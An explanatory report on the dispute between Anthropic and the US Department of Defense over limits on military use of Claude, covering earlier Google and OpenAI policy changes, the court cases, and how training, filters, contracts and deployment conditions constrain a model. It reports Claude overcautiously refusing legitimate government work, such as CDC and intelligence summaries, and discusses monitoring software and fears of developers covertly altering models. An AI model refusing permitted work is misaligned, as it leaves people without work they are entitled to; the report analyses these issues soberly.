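# Disputes between AI developers and the US Department of Defense over limits on military use

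## What are AI developers and the Pentagon arguing about?

The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, buys artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Since late 2025 it has been arguing with one of them, Anthropic, over who may limit the military's use of the company's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon wants to be free to use Claude for anything the law allows. During the negotiations Anthropic gave up most of its limits but still refused to allow two uses: mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. In 2026 the dispute led to a government ban on Anthropic's products and two lawsuits, while other AI developers signed with the Pentagon on different terms.

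Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That name appears in court papers and quotations, but it is a secondary name based on a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the Pentagon's technology chief and exchanged draft contract language with Anthropic for three months. Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, develops Claude and campaigns publicly for AI safety. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and works for the Pentagon under limits that it describes as its own. Google supplies its Gemini models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, supplies Grok.

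### What a frontier model does for a military

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Claude and its competitors are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text. They can summarize documents, answer questions, write computer code and, with access to other software, carry out long tasks on their own. Little of this is specifically military. An intelligence officer with a thousand field reports to read has much the same problem as a lawyer with a thousand contracts. A source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that its main task was sifting through large amounts of intelligence reports. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) also lists modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses.

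Helping to identify targets is the most contentious job. Claude was used for this through the Maven Smart System, military data and targeting software from the contractor Palantir. In Al-Monitor (2026), Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Maven "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and information about troops in one picture. When a commander asks for options, intelligence staff consult the imagery, and the software weighs the available forces and presents possible strikes. Language models made the system usable by more people, who can now ask it questions in ordinary English. An analysis in Defense One (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinated Maven's other parts and simplified the operator's work but did not directly recommend targets. The parts that merge data and assess bomb damage predate language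 models.

Reported figures suggest that Maven has greatly sped up targeting, but they don't separate Claude's contribution from the rest of the system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts targets struck and the second counts targets processed. The military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson worries that the steps leading up to it now run so fast that staff are losing the ability to verify them.

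A model reaches a classified network through other companies. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on Anthropic's partners' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the following steps as undisputed. Anthropic trains the model and supplies it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluations. After approval, the model runs inside the customer's systems, where Anthropic cannot read what users type or change the copy in use.

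The Pentagon grades these cloud systems by Impact Level. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds information classified up to secret. Level 7 is above it. In December 2025, the Pentagon also launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, to give its three million staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon says 1.3 million of them used it in the first five months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

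### Usage policies and the "all lawful uses" clause

A usage policy is a developer's set of written rules on what customers may do with its models, and it binds them through the contract. It is one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure that limits how a model is used. Safeguards also include other contract terms, behavior that the developer trains into the model, filters, and conditions on where and how the model runs. An "all lawful uses" clause (also written "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes") lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, which rules out a usage policy stricter than the law.

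In fall 2025, during talks about bringing Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of the model. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of January 9, Hegseth then called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

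An invented contract shows what the wording changes. Suppose a Pentagon office buys access to a model on these terms:

> The Government may use the Model for any lawful purpose.

An analyst there wants to give the model a year of phone location records for everyone in an American city, which the office has bought from a data broker. The model is to work out where each person sleeps, works and worships, and whom they meet. Assume that the office's lawyers have looked for a law against this and found none. The contract allows the request. Now suppose the developer had insisted on an exception:

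> The Government may use the Model for any lawful purpose, except to compile profiles of people in the United States from bulk data.

The data, the model and the law are unchanged, but the request now breaches the contract. The developer could object, go to court or decline to renew, but it might never find out about the breach. The California court described Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit", which the company cannot enforce by technical means or monitor directly.

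The example resembles the actual dispute. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's concern about spying on Americans applied particularly to the analysis of material such as location records. Amodei writes that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

Accounts of what Anthropic forbids differ. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that the company's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The California court found much narrower limits. It found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic then agreed to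 drop most of the remaining limits, but not the two restrictions.

### Lawfulness, reliability and authority

People on both sides mix up three questions: whether a use is lawful, whether the model is reliable enough for it, and who decides. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The Pentagon can lawfully have a model translate intercepted foreign messages, and nobody disputes its authority to order that, but the model may be poor at the dialect. With the location records, the model may do the job extremely well, and the problem is instead whether the use is lawful or who decides.

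The two sides disagree less about lawfulness than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei writes that to the extent mass surveillance with AI is legal, this is "only because the law has not yet caught up" with what AI can do. His argument does not depend on such surveillance being illegal. An "all lawful uses" clause cannot resolve his objection, because he objects to the current state of the law.

Reliability depends on the model and the task, and it changes as models improve. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly on these grounds. He accepts that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but considers today's frontier models too unreliable to run them. He says Anthropic offered joint research on the problem, which the Pentagon did not take up. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy think tank, told Euronews (2026) that she questions whether these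 models can succeed "in any military settings at all". If she is right, the objection also applies to the intelligence and planning work that Anthropic was glad to support. But in his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Department of War to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model follows human intentions.

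Better models would weaken the case for restricting autonomous weapons, at least the part that rests on error, but strengthen the case for restricting mass surveillance, because the harm Amodei describes comes from AI that is good at assembling scattered data into a picture of someone's life. His argument about surveillance also rests partly on reliability, since Anthropic believed that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

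The most heated disagreement is over who has the authority to set limits. Thubron, in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*, quotes a Pentagon official who said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". According to an account that the California court treated as undisputed, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24 but refused its terms, saying that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon had also said that it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it would accept no limits beyond what US law requires, even on those uses.

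Anthropic does not claim a right to approve operations. Amodei writes that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions" and is free to choose another supplier. Michael alleges that Anthropic did want an approval role, citing its offer to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the Pentagon called in real time. The California court found no evidence that the company sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. The disagreement is therefore over whether a usage policy describes what the company is selling, as Anthropic holds, or gives it a veto agreed in advance, as the Pentagon holds.

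Other suppliers have had to take a position on the same point. The Washington Examiner reports that Google's contract gives the company no "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, but also that companies should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone". How binding these terms are depends on the rest of each contract.

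These questions were also mixed together in court. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped to justify treating Anthropic as a risk; one called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is about reliability and applies to every large language model. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The appeals judges' eventual ruling relied on a fear more specific to Anthropic, that it might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized.

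### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon still bars Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it under a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, but its ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation made under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in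 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. Eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, have agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

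## How were limits on military use settled before 2026?

In 2018 the pressure to limit military AI came from Google's own employees. Google had joined Project Maven, the Pentagon program that later grew into the Maven Smart System, in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon wanted software to help analysts review the video from its 1,100 drones and aim strikes on the Islamic State more accurately. Google's job was to train software to label things in the video, such as cars, buildings and people.

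Google kept its role quiet. ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, held the contract and passed the work to Google under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. According to internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and the program's budget was expected to reach $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told uneasy staff that the contract was worth only $9 million.

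### Google and Project Maven

Reporters revealed the work in March 2018. Google insisted that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", as Global News reported, and Greene assured employees that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. Neither statement bound the military. In an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Trope reprints in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, employees replied that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once it had it. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 employees signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

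On June 1, Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ran out in March 2019. Google kept working until then, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to stop sooner. Defense contracts normally require a supplier to keep working during a dispute with the government, and walking out would have damaged the performance record that agencies check before awarding new contracts. The employees won at the renewal, the one point where Google was free to leave. They had no leverage over the Pentagon, but they had some over Google's managers, who needed to recruit and keep AI engineers and had been warned in the letter that Maven would make this harder.

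In June 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These limits were weaker than those requested in the letter, and Google alone decided whether a project broke the rules.

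Maven continued without Google. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, later found subcontracts from ECS Federal for similar analysis of aerial video, worth $30 million to Microsoft and $20 million to Amazon, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*. Those subcontracts do not mention Maven, so the link is Poulson's inference. The Pentagon also had other companies to choose from. In 2019 the head of its Defense Innovation Unit, which recruits technology companies, said that 60 of them had applied for its latest AI project. Google later won work detecting corrosion on Navy ships and a share of a large CIA cloud contract.

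Google removed its weapons and surveillance pledges on February 4, 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google explained its new principles in a post, *Responsible AI*, that does not mention the deleted pledges. It argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google now promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh its risks. Under that test, it could accept a weapons project that the 2018 wording excluded, without changing its rules again.

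### OpenAI drops its blanket ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then quietly rewrote the policy, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new version dropped the general ban on military work but barred users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons given as an example.

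OpenAI said it wanted to take on some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses would have allowed them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change the policy, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were increasingly interested in its models and the old wording seemed to rule out selling to them. The company made the change on its own authority, since a usage policy belongs to the developer that writes it.

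Critics worried about the uses the narrower ban would permit. Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy stressed compliance with the law over safety. She said that much military work is lawful, but that language models were too inaccurate for it. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, noted that "military" covers more than "weapons". A company could support the command systems around a weapon and still claim to have nothing to do with weapons, which she considered disingenuous. Claude later played this kind of supporting role in the Maven Smart System.

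OpenAI kept its ban on weapons development. Its January 2024 statement to The Washington Times listed developing weapons and communications surveillance among the forbidden uses, though the newspaper later reported, wrongly, that OpenAI had erased the weapons ban too (The Washington Times, 2025). For the work it now allowed, OpenAI (2024) said in October 2024 that its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the company's policies and a set of values, including safety and accountability. It did not commit to publishing their decisions.

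### How Anthropic entered classified work

Anthropic kept its bans but allowed exceptions for the government. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6 of that year, forbade customers to design or produce weapons. It also forbade them to track people without their consent, and gave "battlefield management applications" as one example. Michael was still criticizing the company for that phrase in November 2026. The policy let Anthropic negotiate different terms with some government customers if it judged the contract and other safeguards adequate.

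That June, Anthropic announced a set of these exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to identify covert influence campaigns or to give early warning of military activity. They still could not use it for weapons design, disinformation, censorship or malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) sets out what the company considers before it grants an exception:

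- how well the model suits the task
- the agency's legal powers
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the independent and democratic oversight that the agency is under

The 2026 page also names domestic surveillance among the uses that remain forbidden. The 2024 announcement had not singled it out.

Anthropic still needed access to secure networks, which it gained through its investor Amazon. By June 2024, two Claude models were available in Amazon's cloud marketplace for intelligence agencies. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon agreed to offer Claude on a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The partners said Claude would speed up document review and help officials make urgent decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities".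 Meta opened its Llama models to defense partners at about the same time, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits Anthropic as the first company to get into classified systems.

That head start gave Anthropic leverage. In some cases, Claude models were the only top-tier ones cleared for top secret work, according to officials cited in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025). An agency that disliked Anthropic's terms might have had no comparable model to switch to.

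### The 2025 agreements

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had been using since March. That month the Pentagon also awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both combat and administrative work. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. GenAI.mil opened in December with Google's Gemini as its first model.

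Having four suppliers made the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, although Claude was still ahead on classified networks. The public announcements gave the value of the agreements but little detail about what the military could do with the models. When OpenAI promoted its own classified agreement in 2026, it wrote that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work. OpenAI had an interest in making that comparison, but in Anthropic's case the description fits the California court's finding that the company's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual.

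### The quarrel with the Trump administration

Anthropic's limits first caused serious trouble with the administration when contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies asked to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and the company refused to make an exception. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, described the refusals to Albergotti in September 2025. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how these agencies do their jobs. The officials also worried that the company enforced its policy selectively for political reasons and kept the wording vague so it could interpret the rules broadly. Anthropic declined to comment.

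The officials had a point about the wording. Anthropic's policy did not define domestic surveillance in law enforcement. One clause, which Gizmodo quotes, forbade tracking a person's location or communications "without their consent". Read literally, this ruled out nearly all such tracking by police, even with a warrant, because hardly anyone under police surveillance has consented to it. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which left room for legally authorized monitoring.

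The charge of political bias is weaker. In June 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Anthropic published a policy that barred almost all official police use except for office work and searches for missing persons. The company could still have enforced the rule selectively against Trump's agencies, but Albergotti's report gives no example of an agency that got better treatment.

Albergotti also presented the general case against such limits. An agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to worry about whether it uses Excel to track weapons or pencils, and by this argument it should not have to with an AI model either. The argument applies to every developer's usage policy, but Anthropic drew most of the anger, partly because its restrictions were broader and partly because it was already on bad terms with the White House.

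Those bad terms had several causes. During 2025 Anthropic opposed a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI, Amodei criticized the administration's approach to chip exports, and the company hired several former Biden officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic that fall of trying to manipulate the government with "fearmongering" about AI. Sacks called this a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would favor it. His charge is hard to test, because a company can sincerely believe its warnings and still benefit from the rules it asks for. Amodei replied in October that the administration was making inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies, and stressed views he shared with Vice President JD Vance. In December he met administration officials and several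 senators to try to repair relations. By then the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept any lawful use on GenAI.mil.

### From staff protests to contract terms

Employees had lost much of their influence by this time. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former Google employee who resigned over Maven said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Layoffs across the industry had also weakened workers' bargaining position. In 2026 Google signed a classified contract despite objections from nearly 600 employees.

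Google had concealed its part in Maven behind ECS Federal, but once the protesters of 2018 learned that it was working on drone footage, they could demand that it stop. By late 2025 it was public knowledge that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all worked for the Pentagon, but it was unclear what each contract allowed. A developer's published policy could be a poor guide. In March 2026, Anthropic's public page on exceptions still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and listed malicious cyber operations among the forbidden uses, but the California court later found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had already permitted offensive cyber operations by January.

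## How can a developer limit what its model does on a military network?

A developer can forbid certain requests by contract, but blocking them requires safeguards inside the model or in the computer system around it. Anthropic has both kinds of safeguard on its commercial products. On the Pentagon's classified networks, it still had the model's training and its contract terms, but it could not see what users did or intervene.

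In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refers to "three distinct kinds of restrictions" on Claude, starting with those Anthropic builds into the model. The California court lists three layers of protection on the commercial version: training, the usage policy, and software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only some of this protection. A developer can also set conditions on where its model runs and who operates it.

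### Training a model to decline

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. To make a model decline certain tasks, the developer has it answer many sample requests, grades the answers, and adjusts the weights so that better answers become more likely. This gives the model tendencies rather than a list of banned requests. The tendencies usually carry over to requests that weren't in its training, but the model sometimes refuses harmless work or helps with something it shouldn't.

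Some of Anthropic's training targets specific dangers. According to the D.C. Circuit, the company has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of general principles the company wrote for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, says these principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei says the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

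General principles help when a request is something nobody at the company foresaw, which must happen often in intelligence work, but they make the model harder to predict. A model trained never to help with nerve agents will give much the same answer every time, but with a model that has learned to weigh privacy against usefulness, the customer can't easily tell in advance which requests it will decline.

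Limits that a developer trains into a model are part of the model, so they work without a connection to the developer, but the developer can't revise them after delivery. The California court found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

The two restrictions don't depend on this kind of safeguard. Anthropic says in its complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that it never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It bases its view that Claude isn't ready for these uses on what it knows about the model's general behavior and failures.

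### Filters, contract terms and conditions of deployment

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models. One filter scores a request to the main model for signs of forbidden use, and another scores the answer before the user sees it. If a score is too high, the system can block the exchange or flag it for a person to review. Whoever runs the system can change a filter quickly, without retraining the main model. Filters enforce the developer's rules only if the operator keeps them switched on.

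Claude Gov has a much weaker version of this. The California court found that Claude Gov's monitoring software scores prompts for risk and records the scores, but cannot block a request or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic can't see the scores, so they could at most help the customer check on its own staff.

To enforce its contract terms on a classified network, Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from the Pentagon, a contractor such as Palantir, or a leak.

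A developer can make some uses impractical by restricting how its model is deployed. Cloud-only access keeps the model in a data center that users reach over a network, so the military can't install a copy in a drone. This makes the model hard to use in a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications, though a weapon with a good connection could still use it. Cloud-only access doesn't hinder mass surveillance, which takes place in a data center anyway.

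A developer can also ask for its engineers, with security clearances, to work alongside the military's staff. They might see a breach that the company's other employees could not. How much they saw would depend on their access to users' requests, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling their managers what they found.

| Safeguard | Who can change it, and when | Can the developer see a breach on a classified network? | What happens on a breach |
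|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, by training a new model that the customer then installs | No | The model declines if the training works; otherwise it complies |
| Filters | Whoever runs the system, at any time | Only with access to the records, which Anthropic lacks for Claude Gov | A full filter blocks or flags the request; Claude Gov's monitor only records a score |
| Contract terms | Both parties, at signing, amendment or renewal | No, unless someone reports it | The developer can object, sue or decline to renew |
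| Conditions of deployment | Both parties, through the contract | Possibly, if its own cleared engineers have access | The engineers can object; a cloud-only model stays unavailable elsewhere |

The safeguards that would let a developer detect a breach of its limits also give it some control over military operations. An engineer who sees a forbidden request can report it while the work is still under way, which is close to the veto that Hegseth said he would never accept. Anthropic had almost no such control on classified networks.

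### One request on a classified network

Suppose an analyst gives Claude Gov the phone, travel and payment records of 200,000 people in the United States and asks it to rank the 500 most likely to be working for a foreign power. Assume that no law forbids this and that it counts as mass domestic surveillance under Anthropic's contract.

The model already runs inside the customer's systems, next to the data, so the deployment itself doesn't block the request. The monitoring software scores the prompt, but the request goes through even if the score is very high. On the commercial version of Claude, a filter might have stopped the request and alerted Anthropic.

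Next, the model may decline the request, and this is the only point at which a technical measure could stop it. Claude's training favors privacy, and a ranked list of suspects drawn from 200,000 people's private records is an obvious intrusion. But catching spies is a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Claude also can't check where the records came from or whether a court approved their collection, and the same table could come from an investigation that Anthropic would support, so Claude could plausibly either comply or refuse.

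If Claude complies, the analyst gets the list. The Pentagon has then broken the contract, and Anthropic doesn't know.

Claude would probably refuse to help with a nerve agent, because Anthropic trains it specifically against doing so. The technical protection is strongest for uses like this, which were never part of the dispute with the Pentagon, and weak for the two uses in dispute.

Training helps even less with autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit describes a deployment in which Claude would identify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack are met, and launch a strike. In practice, a model might handle only one step, such as judging whether a vehicle in an image matches a description. The software and procedures around the model determine whether a person reviews the result before a strike. Claude could give the same answer in a system where a person decides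 on each attack and in one where no one does, and have no way to tell which system it is in.

The California court found that Anthropic cannot enforce its Pentagon policy by technical means, while the D.C. Circuit remarked that the company admits to encoding restrictions into Claude. It helps to reconcile these statements that the general limits Anthropic trains into Claude don't reliably match the contract's restrictions. They may block some military requests, including ones the contract permits.

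### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The Pentagon's original allegation was more dramatic. In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of backdoors, or secret ways into the system, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. On March 17 he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation.

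Anthropic answered with sworn statements from Kaplan and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. They said that once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic has no access to it and cannot change it or shut it down. The copy in use is static and new data does not alter its weights, so it can't drift in the way Michael described.

In his next statement, on March 24, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". In August, Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models.

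No evidence supports the allegation of a remote off switch, and the government stopped defending it. Anthropic's two witnesses both worked for the company and had an incentive to play down its control, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and were in the best position to find a hidden connection. Michael told the court that the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

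The government still claimed that Anthropic could change Claude before delivery. According to live notes by Parloff (2026) from a July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow argued that the Pentagon needs the latest models and that each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction without disclosing it. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the government had moved to this argument only after the company showed that it had no control over deployed models.

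Anthropic decides how to train the next Claude. The Pentagon can keep the old version for as long as it likes, but that version will fall behind what the Pentagon's adversaries use. In reply to Anthropic's assurance that it has no "kill switch", the appeals court said that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

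Anthropic can't force a new version on the Pentagon, however, because each one must first pass tests by cloud providers and the Pentagon. According to the California court, the testers give the model prompts that imitate real work, including the situations in which the Pentagon plans to use it, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the D.C. Circuit as relying partly on the company's theoretical ability to "push updates", which makes the process sound automatic.

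The value of this safeguard depends on what the tests can catch. If a new version of Claude regularly declined to summarize battlefield reports, testers would notice quickly. They could more easily miss a change that showed up only in rare circumstances, because no set of tests covers every prompt. Judge Lin gave weight to the government's failure to offer evidence that its tests were inadequate. The D.C. Circuit, applying a different statute, found the Pentagon's fear of a redesigned Claude reasonable, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

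### When Claude refused government work

Claude has refused some requests from government users. In the best documented case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The agency has good reason to ask about dangerous germs, and Claude may have refused because developers deliberately make commercial models cautious about that subject.

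Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and told the Pentagon during the contract talks that the problem was almost resolved. The California court saw no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, the requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. When an analyst makes a routine request for a summary of an intercepted message about a bombing, a model trained for the general public may mistake it for a request for help with violence.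 PJ Media adds that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes the court for relying on the refusals even though Anthropic later resolved them.

As described, none of the refused tasks was mass domestic surveillance or an autonomous attack. The refusals look like ordinary overcaution, a defect that customers can report and developers can fix. Anthropic also stated, and the government did not contradict, that outside the argument over usage restrictions, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. That is hard to reconcile with a CDC complaint serious enough to come up in contract talks.

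The government drew a different lesson from the CDC case. According to Parloff, Harlow argued in July that a safeguard had blocked a permitted use, and that the same thing could happen when the lives of soldiers and civilians were at stake. This could happen even if Anthropic acted in good faith. A refusal that delays a health official by an afternoon could do much more harm to a commander, and a fix weeks later would be too late.

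But the CDC had the wrong product for its work, while the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers, which the Pentagon had tested on its own tasks. The CDC episode shows that a trained limit can block legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would do so.

The Pentagon often mentions these refusals together with an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a military operation, but Claude's behavior was not at issue in that episode. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

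### Is one black box riskier than another?

All these worries arise because nobody can fully inspect a frontier model. Harlow contrasted it with a rifle, which the military can take apart and check against its specifications. The military can't do this with an AI model, and the developer always knows more about the model than the customer does. When Judge Lin suggested that a shipment of drones might also contain hidden software, Harlow replied that AI models are so large and opaque that they differ even from traditional software.

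Mongan answered that this is true of every frontier developer. Judge Lin agreed, and the government conceded as much about Claude. Lin noted that many defense technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Opacity gives OpenAI, Google and xAI the same opportunity to misbehave as Anthropic, so Anthropic is a greater risk only if it is more likely to take that opportunity.

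The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses, its public hostility, and the executive's question showed that the company was untrustworthy. Mongan replied that a saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything and then quietly tamper with the model, and would never pick a public fight over usage restrictions. This is a strong answer to the charge of secret sabotage, especially since the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions already in force.

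It is a weaker answer to the concern that persuaded the D.C. Circuit. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts with noble intentions. A company that sincerely believes some military uses are wrong might train its next model to avoid them, and might see nothing dishonest in doing so. This is easier to imagine because Anthropic already teaches Claude general values through its constitution. On the other hand, when a developer announces its principles, the Pentagon can test whether the model acts on them.

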